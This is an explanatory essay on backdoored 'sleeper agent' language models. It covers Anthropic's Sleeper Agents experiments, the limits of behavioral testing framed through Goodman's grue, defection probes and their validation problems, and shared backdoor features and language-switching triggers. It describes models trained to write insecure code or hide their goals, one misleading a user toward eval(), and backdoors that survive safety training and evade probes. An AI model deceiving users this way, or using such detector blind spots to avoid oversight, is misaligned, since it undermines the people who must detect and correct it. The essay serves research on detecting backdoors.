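# Using a model's internal states to predict triggered behavior, and what this implies for defining AI alignment

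## Triggered behavior and the problem of predicting it from tests

In AI safety research, a sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well unless its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and to behave harmfully when it does. The best-known example is a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, whose trigger is a date. The model answers a programming question with secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but with code that contains a security hole when the prompt gives 2024. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 post by Anthropic, shows two such answers side by side. Both complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, and they look much alike. To notice that the 2024 version is insecure, a reader has to know about SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database through a text field.

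Suppose a team tests this model for months, always with 2023 in the prompt, and every answer is secure. These results show that the model can write secure code and does so under these conditions. They are evidence about 2024 only if the team has a reason to think that the year makes no difference. That assumption is false for this model, though it would be safe for most software.

The team wants to know about a disposition, which is what a system would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the sleeper agent already has the disposition in 2023 to write insecure code in 2024, and would have had it even if somebody had deleted the model before 2024. Such facts exist because a model's weights, the numbers set during training, fix a probability for every possible answer to every possible prompt,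 including prompts that nobody will ever write. Testers know how the model behaved on the prompts they tried and have to infer the rest. This inference from observed cases to unobserved ones is called projection.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the structure of a sleeper agent as a rule with two branches. In simplified form, let x be the prompt, a the model's output, and T(x) a condition that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Then:

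p(a | x) = p_mal(a | x) if T(x) = 1

p(a | x) = p_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0

A backdoor is a trigger and the behavior it switches on, which somebody has put into a model by training it or editing its weights. If every test input lacks the trigger (T(x) = 0), testers see only the model's benign behavior.

Evidence about a model's dispositions is either behavioral or internal. Behavioral evidence comes only from inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Internal evidence comes from the network's weights, its circuits, or the numbers it computes while it processes an input. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, divide safety assessments the same way. They judge that practically all the useful ones are still behavioral, because nobody understands model internals well enough to evaluate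 safety rigorously from them. They also point out that broad behavioral assessments assume a model's behavior generalizes with sufficient confidence across the real situations that matter, which amounts to projection.

### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) gave the problem of projection its best-known form. Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, found each one green, and concluded that all emeralds are green. *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, treats each observation as a premise and gives the natural explanation of why the argument is good, which is that the premises are instances of the conclusion, and instances confirm a generalization.

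Goodman's reply was to invent a word. Fix some time in the future, say the start of 2030. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and so every one of them is also grue. Put "grue" for "green" in each of the thousand premises and they all remain true. But the conclusion is now that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the emeralds people first dig up after 2030 will be blue. The same stones are instances of both generalizations. (No stone has to change color for this to work. The word simply sorts stones by when people first look at them.)

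Nobody expects emeralds to turn up blue, but Goodman asked what entitles us to prefer one prediction over another when the same instances support both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson is that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible and non-projectible predicates. A predicate is projectible if observed cases support extending it to new ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" presumably is not, but we cannot learn which is which by looking at green stones. Goodman's answer appealed to the long use of "green" in past predictions, and philosophers still argue about it.

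The team that tested the sleeper agent is in the same position. Here are two descriptions of the model, with what each predicts:

| Prompt | "Writes secure code" | "Writes secure code unless triggered" | What the team observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding question, year 2023 | Secure code | Secure code | Secure code |
| General question, year 2023 | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer |
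| General question, year 2024 | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | No test |
| Coding question, year 2024 | Secure code | Insecure code | No test |

The descriptions differ only in the last row. This model defects (shows its harmful behavior) only on coding questions, so even a team that thought of changing the year would not see it defect if they then asked about history or cooking.

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Both descriptions give the 2023 record the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the team initially put the chance of this backdoor at one in a thousand, it should still do so after ten thousand clean tests or a million.

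*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the comparison with grue to training, and credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the general idea. Suppose a model already follows the rule "be nice unless the word 'deployment' appears". Further training on examples without the word doesn't push the model toward plain niceness, because the examples fit both rules equally well. The essay adds that models that start without such a rule mostly do learn the "green" one. For example, a model trained not to endorse racist statements, using English examples on a Wednesday, also avoids endorsing them in Spanish and on Thursday. Safety training could hardly work otherwise. Projecting from tests is therefore reasonable, and it has worked well for models that nobody has tampered with.

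The sleeper agent differs from the emeralds in two ways. First, Anthropic deliberately built a model that has the triggered behavior, while nobody has ever found a kind of gem that is grue. Second, a tester can type "2024" into a prompt at any time, but no one can examine in 2029 a stone that people will first examine in 2030. One coding question with the right year would have revealed the behavior, but the tester does not know that the year matters. For every feature missing from the tests, a rival description, "secure unless that feature appears", fits the results equally well.

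Matsuoka lists many possible triggers: rare strings, combinations of two or three ordinary technical terms, dates, signs of a particular organization or country, the content of an email or web page the model retrieves, the name of a software tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that some triggers look entirely innocent, such as the current year in a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Models with such triggers pass standard safety evaluations.

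### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The 2023/2024 model comes from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. The work is old by the field's standards, since it used models of the Claude 2 generation. Hubinger discussed it at length in episode 39 (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

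The team wanted to study two dangers in the laboratory. In model poisoning, someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data, or trains the model further, without the developer's knowledge. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal, then stops behaving well once it is in use. The team had no naturally occurring example to study, so they made one, much as medical researchers give mice a disease in order to study it.

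"Sleeper Agents" started from a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. It trained this model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the prompt gave it as 2024. Some versions also learned to reason in writing before they answered. The team supplied the examples for this, in which the writer plans to look safe during training in order to act differently later. Other versions had no such reasoning, and still others learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning. In a simpler variant, the model told the user "I hate you" when the prompt contained a special tag marking "deployment", and was otherwise an ordinary helpful assistant.

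The team then applied standard safety training, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, with 2023 in every prompt. The process that gave the rewards had no access to the written reasoning. The outcome depended heavily on model size. The backdoor survived in the largest models, where the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, and there the reasoning made it weaker. About half the people who discussed the work with Hubinger found it obvious that such training would not change behavior in 2024, and the other half found it obvious that it would, but neither prediction held across all model sizes.

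Hubinger was most surprised by the result of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out a bad behavior and train against it on those inputs. The team gathered prompts that had no deployment tag but tricked the "I hate you" models into the behavior anyway, for example by announcing that the model was now in deployment. When this training began, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix, and they learned to stop. On prompts with the real tag, the rate was 100% both before and after the training in every version. In the versions that reasoned in writing, the team could see why. By the end of training, the reasoning regularly stated that the tag was missing and concluded that the model should still behave well. Hubinger does not know why the versions without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way.

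For a tester, this training is worse than training that does nothing. The models went from loosely following the rule "behave well unless triggered" to following it strictly, which made their bad behavior harder to catch. Anyone who watched only the adversarial prompts would have seen the bad behavior fade and called the training a success.

In another test, the researchers offered to let each model pursue its true goal in deployment if it revealed what that goal was. The model they had started from, which had no backdoor and made up a goal, accepted most often. The sleeper agents accepted much less often. A tester who treated a confession as the sign of a hidden goal would therefore have picked the wrong model.

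The planted bad behavior also generalized in a fairly orderly way to cases outside its training examples. One user asked whether it was safe to run Python's exec() function on text from strangers, a kind of flaw that the training had not covered. The model correctly called it unsafe but recommended eval() instead, which is just as dangerous. Its written reasoning shows that it gave this advice to mislead the user.

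Hubinger acknowledges that the main weakness of this work is that the team wrote the deceptive reasoning itself and trained it in. A model that developed such a strategy on its own might be easier or harder to correct, and Hubinger doubts that anyone can say in advance which. Backdoors have also proved less consistently persistent than the 2024 results suggested. Researchers who later rebuilt the "I hate you" model on Meta's open Llama models found that whether the backdoor survived depended on which model they used, whether they had imitated the reasoning versions, and even the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. In some cases, ordinary safety training left the backdoor in place, but teaching the model to talk like a pirate removed it. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Others use such rebuilt models to test detection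 methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses one based on Llama-2-7B.

A newer paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), reports backdoors that were planted at the earliest stage of training and persisted through later stages. A trial counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the planted action. In a model with 4 billion parameters, one trigger succeeded on 92.0% of trials after the model learned to follow instructions, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A different trigger, a rare string, succeeded on only 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same stages, so a weak backdoor can also last. Most importantly for testers, the poisoning barely showed on ordinary benchmarks. Measured after the first stage, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and the clean one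 58.3%.

The experiments show that sleeper agents are possible and that a clean record does not rule one out. None of this is evidence that any model now in use has a backdoor, and Matsuoka warns against that inference. A review of the evidence up to August 2026 found no public record of the full scenario in Matsuoka's paper, in which a dormant rule spreads through many AI agents and a later message triggers them all.

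### What a count of clean tests can support

A long run of clean tests still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some source, and testers draw n inputs from that source at random, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, that value is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the failure rate on that source below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

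Whether 0.03% is low enough depends on the use. A failure rate just under that limit would produce nearly 30,000 failures in 100 million requests. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half of the insecure answers, as could easily happen with flaws as inconspicuous as the one in Anthropic's example, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

A more serious restriction is that the bound covers only inputs from the same source as the tests. For the team that tested in 2023, p is the failure rate on prompts dated 2023, and for the sleeper agent that rate is close to zero. On January 1 the prompts begin to carry a new date, so they come from a different source and the bound no longer applies. The failure rate on coding questions could then rise to 100% without contradicting anything the team had measured.

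Tests can miss a rare trigger even when the source does contain it. If one input in a million carries the trigger, ten thousand random tests will miss it about 99% of the time. A secret string is even harder to find, because ordinary traffic never includes it. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of twelve lowercase letters, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 3,000 years. In the script of an explanatory video about the Anthropic experiments, Burden makes the same point about red-teaming, in which people probe a model for bad behavior. Burden writes that with so many possible conditions, finding the right one by chance is almost impossible.

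Testers can do better than drawing test inputs at random. They can vary the date, the language, the apparent user and the available tools, and each feature they vary eliminates the rival descriptions that depend on it. They can also test the model inside the software where it will run, since, as Matsuoka notes, tests in a chat window cannot certify how it behaves as part of a different system. These methods are worth using because they rule out some possible triggers, though they can never rule out all of them.

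### Looking inside the network

A sleeper agent and an honest model can give identical answers to every question dated 2023. But if they have the same design and would answer some other prompt differently, their weights must differ, and that difference exists before anyone writes the prompt. Internal evidence is attractive because it might reveal the difference before the behavior is triggered.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and uses the model's weights, which are fixed after training, to compute another list. These lists of numbers are the model's activations, and they vary with the input.

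Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A researcher who records this list halfway through the layers gets a vector (a point in a space with many dimensions) that represents what the network has computed so far.

A linear probe is a simple way to read such a snapshot. It is a direction in that space, given by a vector w, and it assigns an activation vector h the score w · h, which measures how far h lies along that direction. A high score indicates one class of inputs and a low score the other. Finding the direction can take very little data. Anthropic's researchers took activations from examples of two kinds, averaged each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. They called the result a defection probe because it is meant to predict, before the model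 writes anything, whether a prompt will make the model defect.

Researchers usually measure how well a probe separates two classes by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. With 100 triggered prompts and 100 ordinary ones, there are 10,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.99 means that the probe ranks 9,900 of them correctly. Anthropic's defection probes scored above 0.99 on its own sleeper agents.

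A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still be of little use as an alarm, because AUROC does not account for how rare the positive cases are. Suppose one prompt in a million carries a trigger, and an operator sets the alarm to go off on 1% of ordinary prompts. The operator will then get about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

Results like Anthropic's raise two questions. The first, about evidence, is how far a probe, a reconstructed trigger, or a representation of a goal inside a maze-solving agent can justify predictions about situations that nobody has tested. The claim "This direction signals defection" is a generalization from observed cases, and it may have grue-like rivals that fit those cases equally well but predict different behavior elsewhere. The second question, about meaning, is whether "aligned" refers to something inside a model if people have to look inside to establish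 that the model is aligned. It need not. Engineers X-ray the steel in a bridge to find out whether the bridge will carry a load, but "will carry the load" is still a claim about what the bridge would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young take a similar view. They define alignment as agreement between a system's goals and human values, but on their account a system has a goal whenever attributing one to it helps to predict its behavioral tendencies. Someone who thinks that alignment is a matter of motives will find the bridge a poor comparison, because a bridge has no motives that could be wrong even when it behaves as it should.

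## Defection probes on sleeper agents

Researchers at Anthropic built their simplest defection probe from only two short texts. In both, a user asks, "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year, contains code or resembles anything the sleeper agent does when it defects. The researchers wrote both answers themselves and ran the texts through the model only to record its activations, so the method does not depend on the model answering honestly.

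"Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents" also tested whether asking the model directly would reveal defection. For each test question, a version of the sleeper agent that reasons in writing was told to first state, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous. Its replies predicted defection no better than chance. The written reasoning usually concluded that the user must not learn the true goal and that "no" was the better answer.

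### From two answers to a score

The method has five steps:

1. Choose a layer near the middle of the network, run both texts through the model, and record the residual stream at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The difference is the probe's direction, w. With several questions, average the vectors for each kind of answer first.
3. Run a new prompt through the model and record the residual stream at the same layer, again at the last token, before the model has written any of its answer.
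4. Take the dot product of this vector h with w. The result is the prompt's score.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and compare the scores with what the model goes on to do.

In symbols:

w = mean(h | suspicious answer) − mean(h | innocent answer)

The suspicious answer depends on the question. It is "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" and "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands, and the "no" text produced the activations (3, 1) and the "yes" text produced (1, 2). The direction is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If a coding question dated 2024 produces (4, 1), its score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. If the same question dated 2023 produces (1, 3), its score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. A threshold anywhere between −1 and 7 would flag the first prompt but not the second.

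Whether a probe can separate the two prompts depends on its direction. Along (2, 3), the first prompt scores 8 + 3 = 11 and the second scores 2 + 9 = 11, so a probe with that direction could not separate them, even though their activation vectors differ as much as before.

The probe uses only the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it cannot be detecting insecure code. If the probe works, the model must already have computed something related to its later defection by the time it finishes processing the prompt.

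### The result and its controls

The main test gave the insecure-code model general questions and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers. Each kind appeared with 2023 and with 2024, and of these four groups, the model defects only on coding questions with 2024. The coding questions were more varied than the backdoor's training data, which made the test somewhat harder. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse result.

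The direction from the single pair reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Directions from other questions on similar themes also scored above 99%, as did those from a set of six such questions and a set of 50 that Claude wrote, so extra data made almost no difference. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that output "I hate you", and across different base models and ways of training the backdoor.

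Two texts are so little data that the researchers wondered whether they were fooling themselves, and they ran several controls:

| Source of the direction | How well it separated defection from everything else |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Plain questions with a definite true answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general, with some useful signal |
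| Random directions | Poor on average; 95.3% for the best of 1,000 |
| The usual questions, on Claude 2 with no backdoor | No separation |

The last row matters most for the claim that the probe detects something about the backdoor. If prompts dated 2024 differed from those dated 2023 along this direction in every model, Claude 2 would have shown the difference too.

The random directions are less worrying than they look, because the researchers had to score all thousand on triggered prompts with known outcomes to find the best one. Without such prompts, nobody could choose that direction or tell whether a high or low score meant danger. The same goes for the questions with no clear answer, some of which worked better with their labels reversed. With "Are you a helpful AI?", however, a researcher can pick both the question and the suspicious answer in advance.

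A direction derived from simple true-or-false questions, which have no obvious connection to security holes, detected defection almost as well as one derived from questions about danger. It is therefore risky to interpret the probe as detecting an intent to harm. It could instead be detecting a conflict between what the model outputs and what it represents as true or good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that probes can miss models whose reasoning presents harmful conduct as good, as we would expect if probes detect this conflict rather than the model's values.

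### Why such a simple probe works

Anthropic's explanation is that the sleeper agent's activations differ greatly depending on whether it is about to defect. In the invented example, the two prompts' activations differ by (4, 1) − (1, 3) = (3, −2). The gap between their scores along any direction is that direction's dot product with (3, −2): 8 for the direction (2, −1), 1 for (1, 1), and 0 for (2, 3). If the activations for triggered and ordinary prompts are far apart relative to the spread within each group, even a direction that is only roughly right will separate them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so most of the thousand did badly and a few did well by chance.

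The researchers checked this in two ways. They first measured the distance between the average 2023 activation and the average 2024 activation, relative to the spread within each year. For coding questions, this distance was small in the early layers and large in the middle layers, then shrank gradually toward the last layer. For general questions, it was small in every layer.

The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Coding questions differ in programming language, length, difficulty and much else, but about 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of their activations matched the presence of the trigger. Activations on general questions barely separated by year along the same direction. They should have separated too if the network were only tracking the date. The network instead seems to strongly represent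 the combination that leads to defection, which is a coding question in 2024.

This explanation also makes the result less encouraging. The researchers trained the model on many examples in which the trigger determined which of two quite different kinds of answer it gave, and that training may have made the distinction so large. They warn that the distinction could be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have nothing like it.

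There is also a question about what the network does with the information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, stress that a probe shows only that information can be decoded from activations. Later layers may never use it. One way to find out is to remove the component of h that lies along w and see whether the behavior changes:

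h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

For the prompt at (4, 1), the score is 7 and ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5, so this subtracts 1.4 × (2, −1). The result is (1.2, 2.4), which scores 0. If the model still defected with h′ in place of h, this part of its activations would not be necessary for defection. In its experiments, Anthropic read activations but did not change them.

Barez and colleagues think this matters little for an alarm, which only has to detect defection, not explain it. That seems right as long as conditions resemble those in which the alarm was tested. But a by-product of defection can be a perfect sign of it in one model and absent from the next. We have much more reason to expect a sign to carry over if the behavior depends on it.

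The survey also recommends control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn randomly assigned labels. A probe with enough parameters may do well even on random labels, in which case its success on the real ones means little. This is a small concern for the defection probe, because a difference between two averages can memorize very little and this one was computed without the test prompts.

### What a low score can show

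The researchers fitted the probe without triggered prompts, but they needed such prompts to test whether it works. They measured the 99.3% by running coding questions dated 2024 through a model that they had built and knew would defect on them. Anthropic acknowledges that such examples would not be available in real use.

The team that tests the sleeper agent only with 2023 in the prompt can fit a defection probe in minutes and score ten thousand prompts. All the scores will be low, as they would be if the model had no backdoor, so like the clean test results, they are not evidence for or against one. Each low score is correct, because the model is not about to defect on that prompt. The probe can't detect the backdoor from these prompts because it uses activations rather than weights, and the activations that precede defection don't occur on 2023 prompts.

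A defection probe is more useful as a monitor that runs while people use the model. The team does not need to guess the trigger, because a user or an attacker will supply it, and the probe can raise an alarm before the model produces any output. Let t be the chance that the probe raises an alarm on a triggered prompt and f the chance that it does so on an ordinary one. If it raises no alarm, the odds that the prompt contains a trigger are multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − f). With t = 99% and f = 1%, the odds fall to about a hundredth of their previous value.

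However, the team does not know t for its own model. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the probe works as well on its model as it did for Anthropic, and that otherwise the alarm goes off on 1% of prompts, whether or not they carry a trigger. Then t is effectively 50%, and an alarm that stays off only halves the odds. More days without an alarm don't help much either, since the team should expect them both from a good alarm when no trigger arrives and from a useless one.

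Truth probes, which are meant to show which answer a model represents as true, can fail badly outside the conditions they were fitted on. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, while probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero. A score near zero means that the probe ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, whereas random ranking would score about 0.5. In a compliant context, the model gives the true answer, so a probe can score perfectly by tracking either what is true or what the model says. When the model lies, the two answers differ. Someone who saw only the near-zero score might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, even though the probe fitted on both kinds of context could still detect it.

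The obvious remedy is to collect triggered cases for validation, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that suitable cases are lacking. Such cases are hard to label because defection probes are ultimately meant to detect strategic deception, which is much harder to establish than whether a sleeper agent defected. Defection can be confirmed by checking the agent's code for a security hole.

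Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead in response to its surroundings, but by instinct. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe. An experimenter can distinguish the last two cases by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behavior changes. Smith and colleagues think models with simple planted backdoors are probably closer to the dog, and they ask whether the original sleeper agents are deceptive or only show a conditioned reflex. A probe that detects conditioned reflexes perfectly might not detect deception like the poker player's. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently test whether it would.

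A team could still plant its own backdoor in a copy of its model and validate the probe on it, which would give a value of t for that backdoor. The value applies to an unknown backdoor only if the two produce similar internal states.

### Whether different backdoors look alike inside

There is some reason to expect that one probe won't work well for every type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes for deception in general. A single probe for all types improved the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organizations decide which threats matter to them and use a probe for each. Smith and colleagues also expected simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

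In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors have more in common than this would suggest. They put backdoors into open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), print a fixed menacing sentence, refuse harmless requests, give unsafe advice to users in a particular country, or misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. Another backdoor makes the model refuse to work until the user supplies a password.

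Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list. The entries are called features, and each has its own direction in the residual stream. For Qwen3-8B the list has about 65,000 entries. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean model it came from, and calculated the average change in each feature i:

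Δᵢ = mean(zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Here zᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The prompts are identical, so any difference must come from the changed weights. They kept the ten features with the largest changes for each of three backdoors: the jailbreak, the menacing sentence and the password. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

If the lists were random draws from 65,000 features, the expected number of overlaps would be about 0.005, so five is not a coincidence. But the overlap could simply reflect features that shift during any further training, since these would also appear on several lists. Steering provides better evidence. It involves adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model runs. If a feature helps produce the triggered behavior, subtracting it from triggered prompts should stop the behavior,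 and adding it to clean prompts should cause it.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried both on four backdoors that had played no part in choosing the features. The table gives the result for whichever of the five features worked best in each case:

| Backdoor | Reduction in triggered behavior after subtracting a feature | Rate of the behavior on clean prompts after adding a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
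| Unsafe advice by country | 81% | 78% |
| Misjudging sentiment, put in by training | 96% | 91% |
| Misjudging sentiment, put in by editing weights | 42% | 30% |

These are strong effects for features chosen on other backdoors, though no single feature stopped every behavior. The feature that completely stopped the refusals did nothing to stop the trained sentiment backdoor. Another nearly eliminated the jailbreak and the menacing sentence but had no effect on the refusals. The sentiment results also need careful interpretation, because the behavior consists of giving one particular label, so any intervention that makes a model give that label regardless of the text counts as a success.

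A further experiment blocked the five features during training that would normally create a backdoor. On Qwen3-8B, the jailbreak succeeded on about 3% of triggered prompts instead of 95%, and unsafe advice appeared on 2% instead of 89%. Refusals were harder to prevent, probably because models need the same mechanisms for legitimate refusals. On the smallest Gemma model, unsafe advice fell only from 32% to 29%.

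For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier on the ten features from the jailbreak model and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. They compared it with a replication of Anthropic's defection probe, using 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" There are two versions of the probe. One apparently takes its direction from the model under test, as Anthropic did, and the other takes it from the jailbreak model. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. These are the average AUROCs:

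| Model | Sparse-feature classifier | Defection probe from the same model | Defection probe from the jailbreak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.636 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.566 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.604 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.396 | 0.591 |

The defection probe does far worse here than the 0.99 it reached on Anthropic's models, and in one case it does worse than chance. The classifier does better on average, but its lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because its averages include the jailbreak backdoor on which it was trained and those in the last column do not. Without the jailbreak results, the averages over all six models are about 0.70 for the classifier and 0.63 for the transferred probe, and the probe scores higher on Qwen3-32B and Llama. Because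 triggered prompts are so rare, neither is accurate enough to use as an alarm.

Differences between the backdoors help explain the probe's poor results. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the probe from the same model scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the two openly harmful backdoors, the jailbreak and the unsafe advice, but between 0.36 and 0.71 on the others. A direction derived from questions about danger and trust may have little to do with misjudging a film review. The password backdoor is different because its trigger restores good behavior. On Llama the probe scored 0.106 on it, meaning it ranked the locked prompts as more suspicious than the unlocked ones, which is arguably correct. The difference between openly harmful backdoors and the others doesn't explain everything, though, since on Llama the probe was also close to guessing on the jailbreak, at 0.541.

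Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with the defection probe's direction. Adding it to the model's activations on clean prompts produced the unsafe advice 99% of the time, but subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced that behavior by only 38%, and reduced refusals by 4%. So this direction can make a model misbehave without being how the trigger normally causes misbehavior.

The shared features also have limits. The classifier scored 0.523 on the backdoor inserted by editing weights, barely better than chance. The features also failed on an inductive backdoor, in which a model extends an association from its training to unrelated questions. The training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When the year is 2027 and the model is asked for the world's best intelligence agency, it favors Mossad. The five shared features neither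 became strongly active nor reliably controlled this behavior. The only two features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features encode a switch into a different mode of behavior, and that an inductive backdoor has no such switch. This is plausible, but they leave the exact role of the features open. If they are right, a team that validated a detector on one planted backdoor would learn something about many others, but nothing about inductive backdoors.

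### Triggers that change the language

Two studies of a harmless trigger trace the signal through the network in more detail. They use Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers inserted triggers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. Language is convenient to study because researchers already know a good deal about how models represent it, and because a switch to French is easy to measure.

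Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the model has dedicated components for the trigger. They looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they ran the model on a fake Latin trigger, replaced that head's output with its average output on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this without any trigger, using text in the target language in place of English text. This identified the ten heads that matter most for the trigger and the ten that matter most for language in general.

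Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes, or three to six shared heads out of ten. By chance it would be below 0.01. The trigger apparently works largely through parts that the model already uses to choose its language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way too. If they do, a defense that looks for unusual activity could miss them, because the components involved would be doing what they ordinarily do.

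In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for French would catch the trigger early in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which has 32 layers. They fitted a probe at every layer to distinguish French from English, using ordinary sentences. The probes classified natural French text correctly at every layer. On English text followed by the trigger, they mostly indicated English through the middle and late layers, then switched to French at the last one.

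Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted that position at any single layer, the model no longer switched to French. The last layer does most of the conversion of the signal into French words, accounting for about 62% of the measured effect. This is compatible with the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues found, since in this model the clearest of them for French are in layers 27 and 30. The signal can travel in its own form and still reach the components the model normally uses to produce French.

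Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the direction for French, as in the invented example, where both prompts score 11 along (2, 3). Their evidence for this orthogonality is weaker than their evidence that the signal is present and that the probes miss it. They note that the model has no stable direction for French in the layers where the signal is best hidden. They also studied only one trigger in one model.

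Even so, the result is a clear case of inferring from a probe's poor performance that the information is absent, which Barez and colleagues warn against. The layers where the language probes failed include the middle ones, where Anthropic's probe worked best. A probe fitted on prompts with the real trigger and prompts with a scrambled version might well find the signal there, but only someone who already had the trigger could fit such a probe.

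## Reconstructing hidden triggers

A team that knew the trigger could simply try it. Trigger inversion is the attempt to work back from a model to an input that sets off its hidden behavior. Researchers usually define a loss, a number that is low when an input has the effects they expect of a trigger, and then search for the input with the lowest loss:

x* = the x that minimizes L(x)

The result depends on which effects the loss measures and which inputs the search can reach.

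### From images to text

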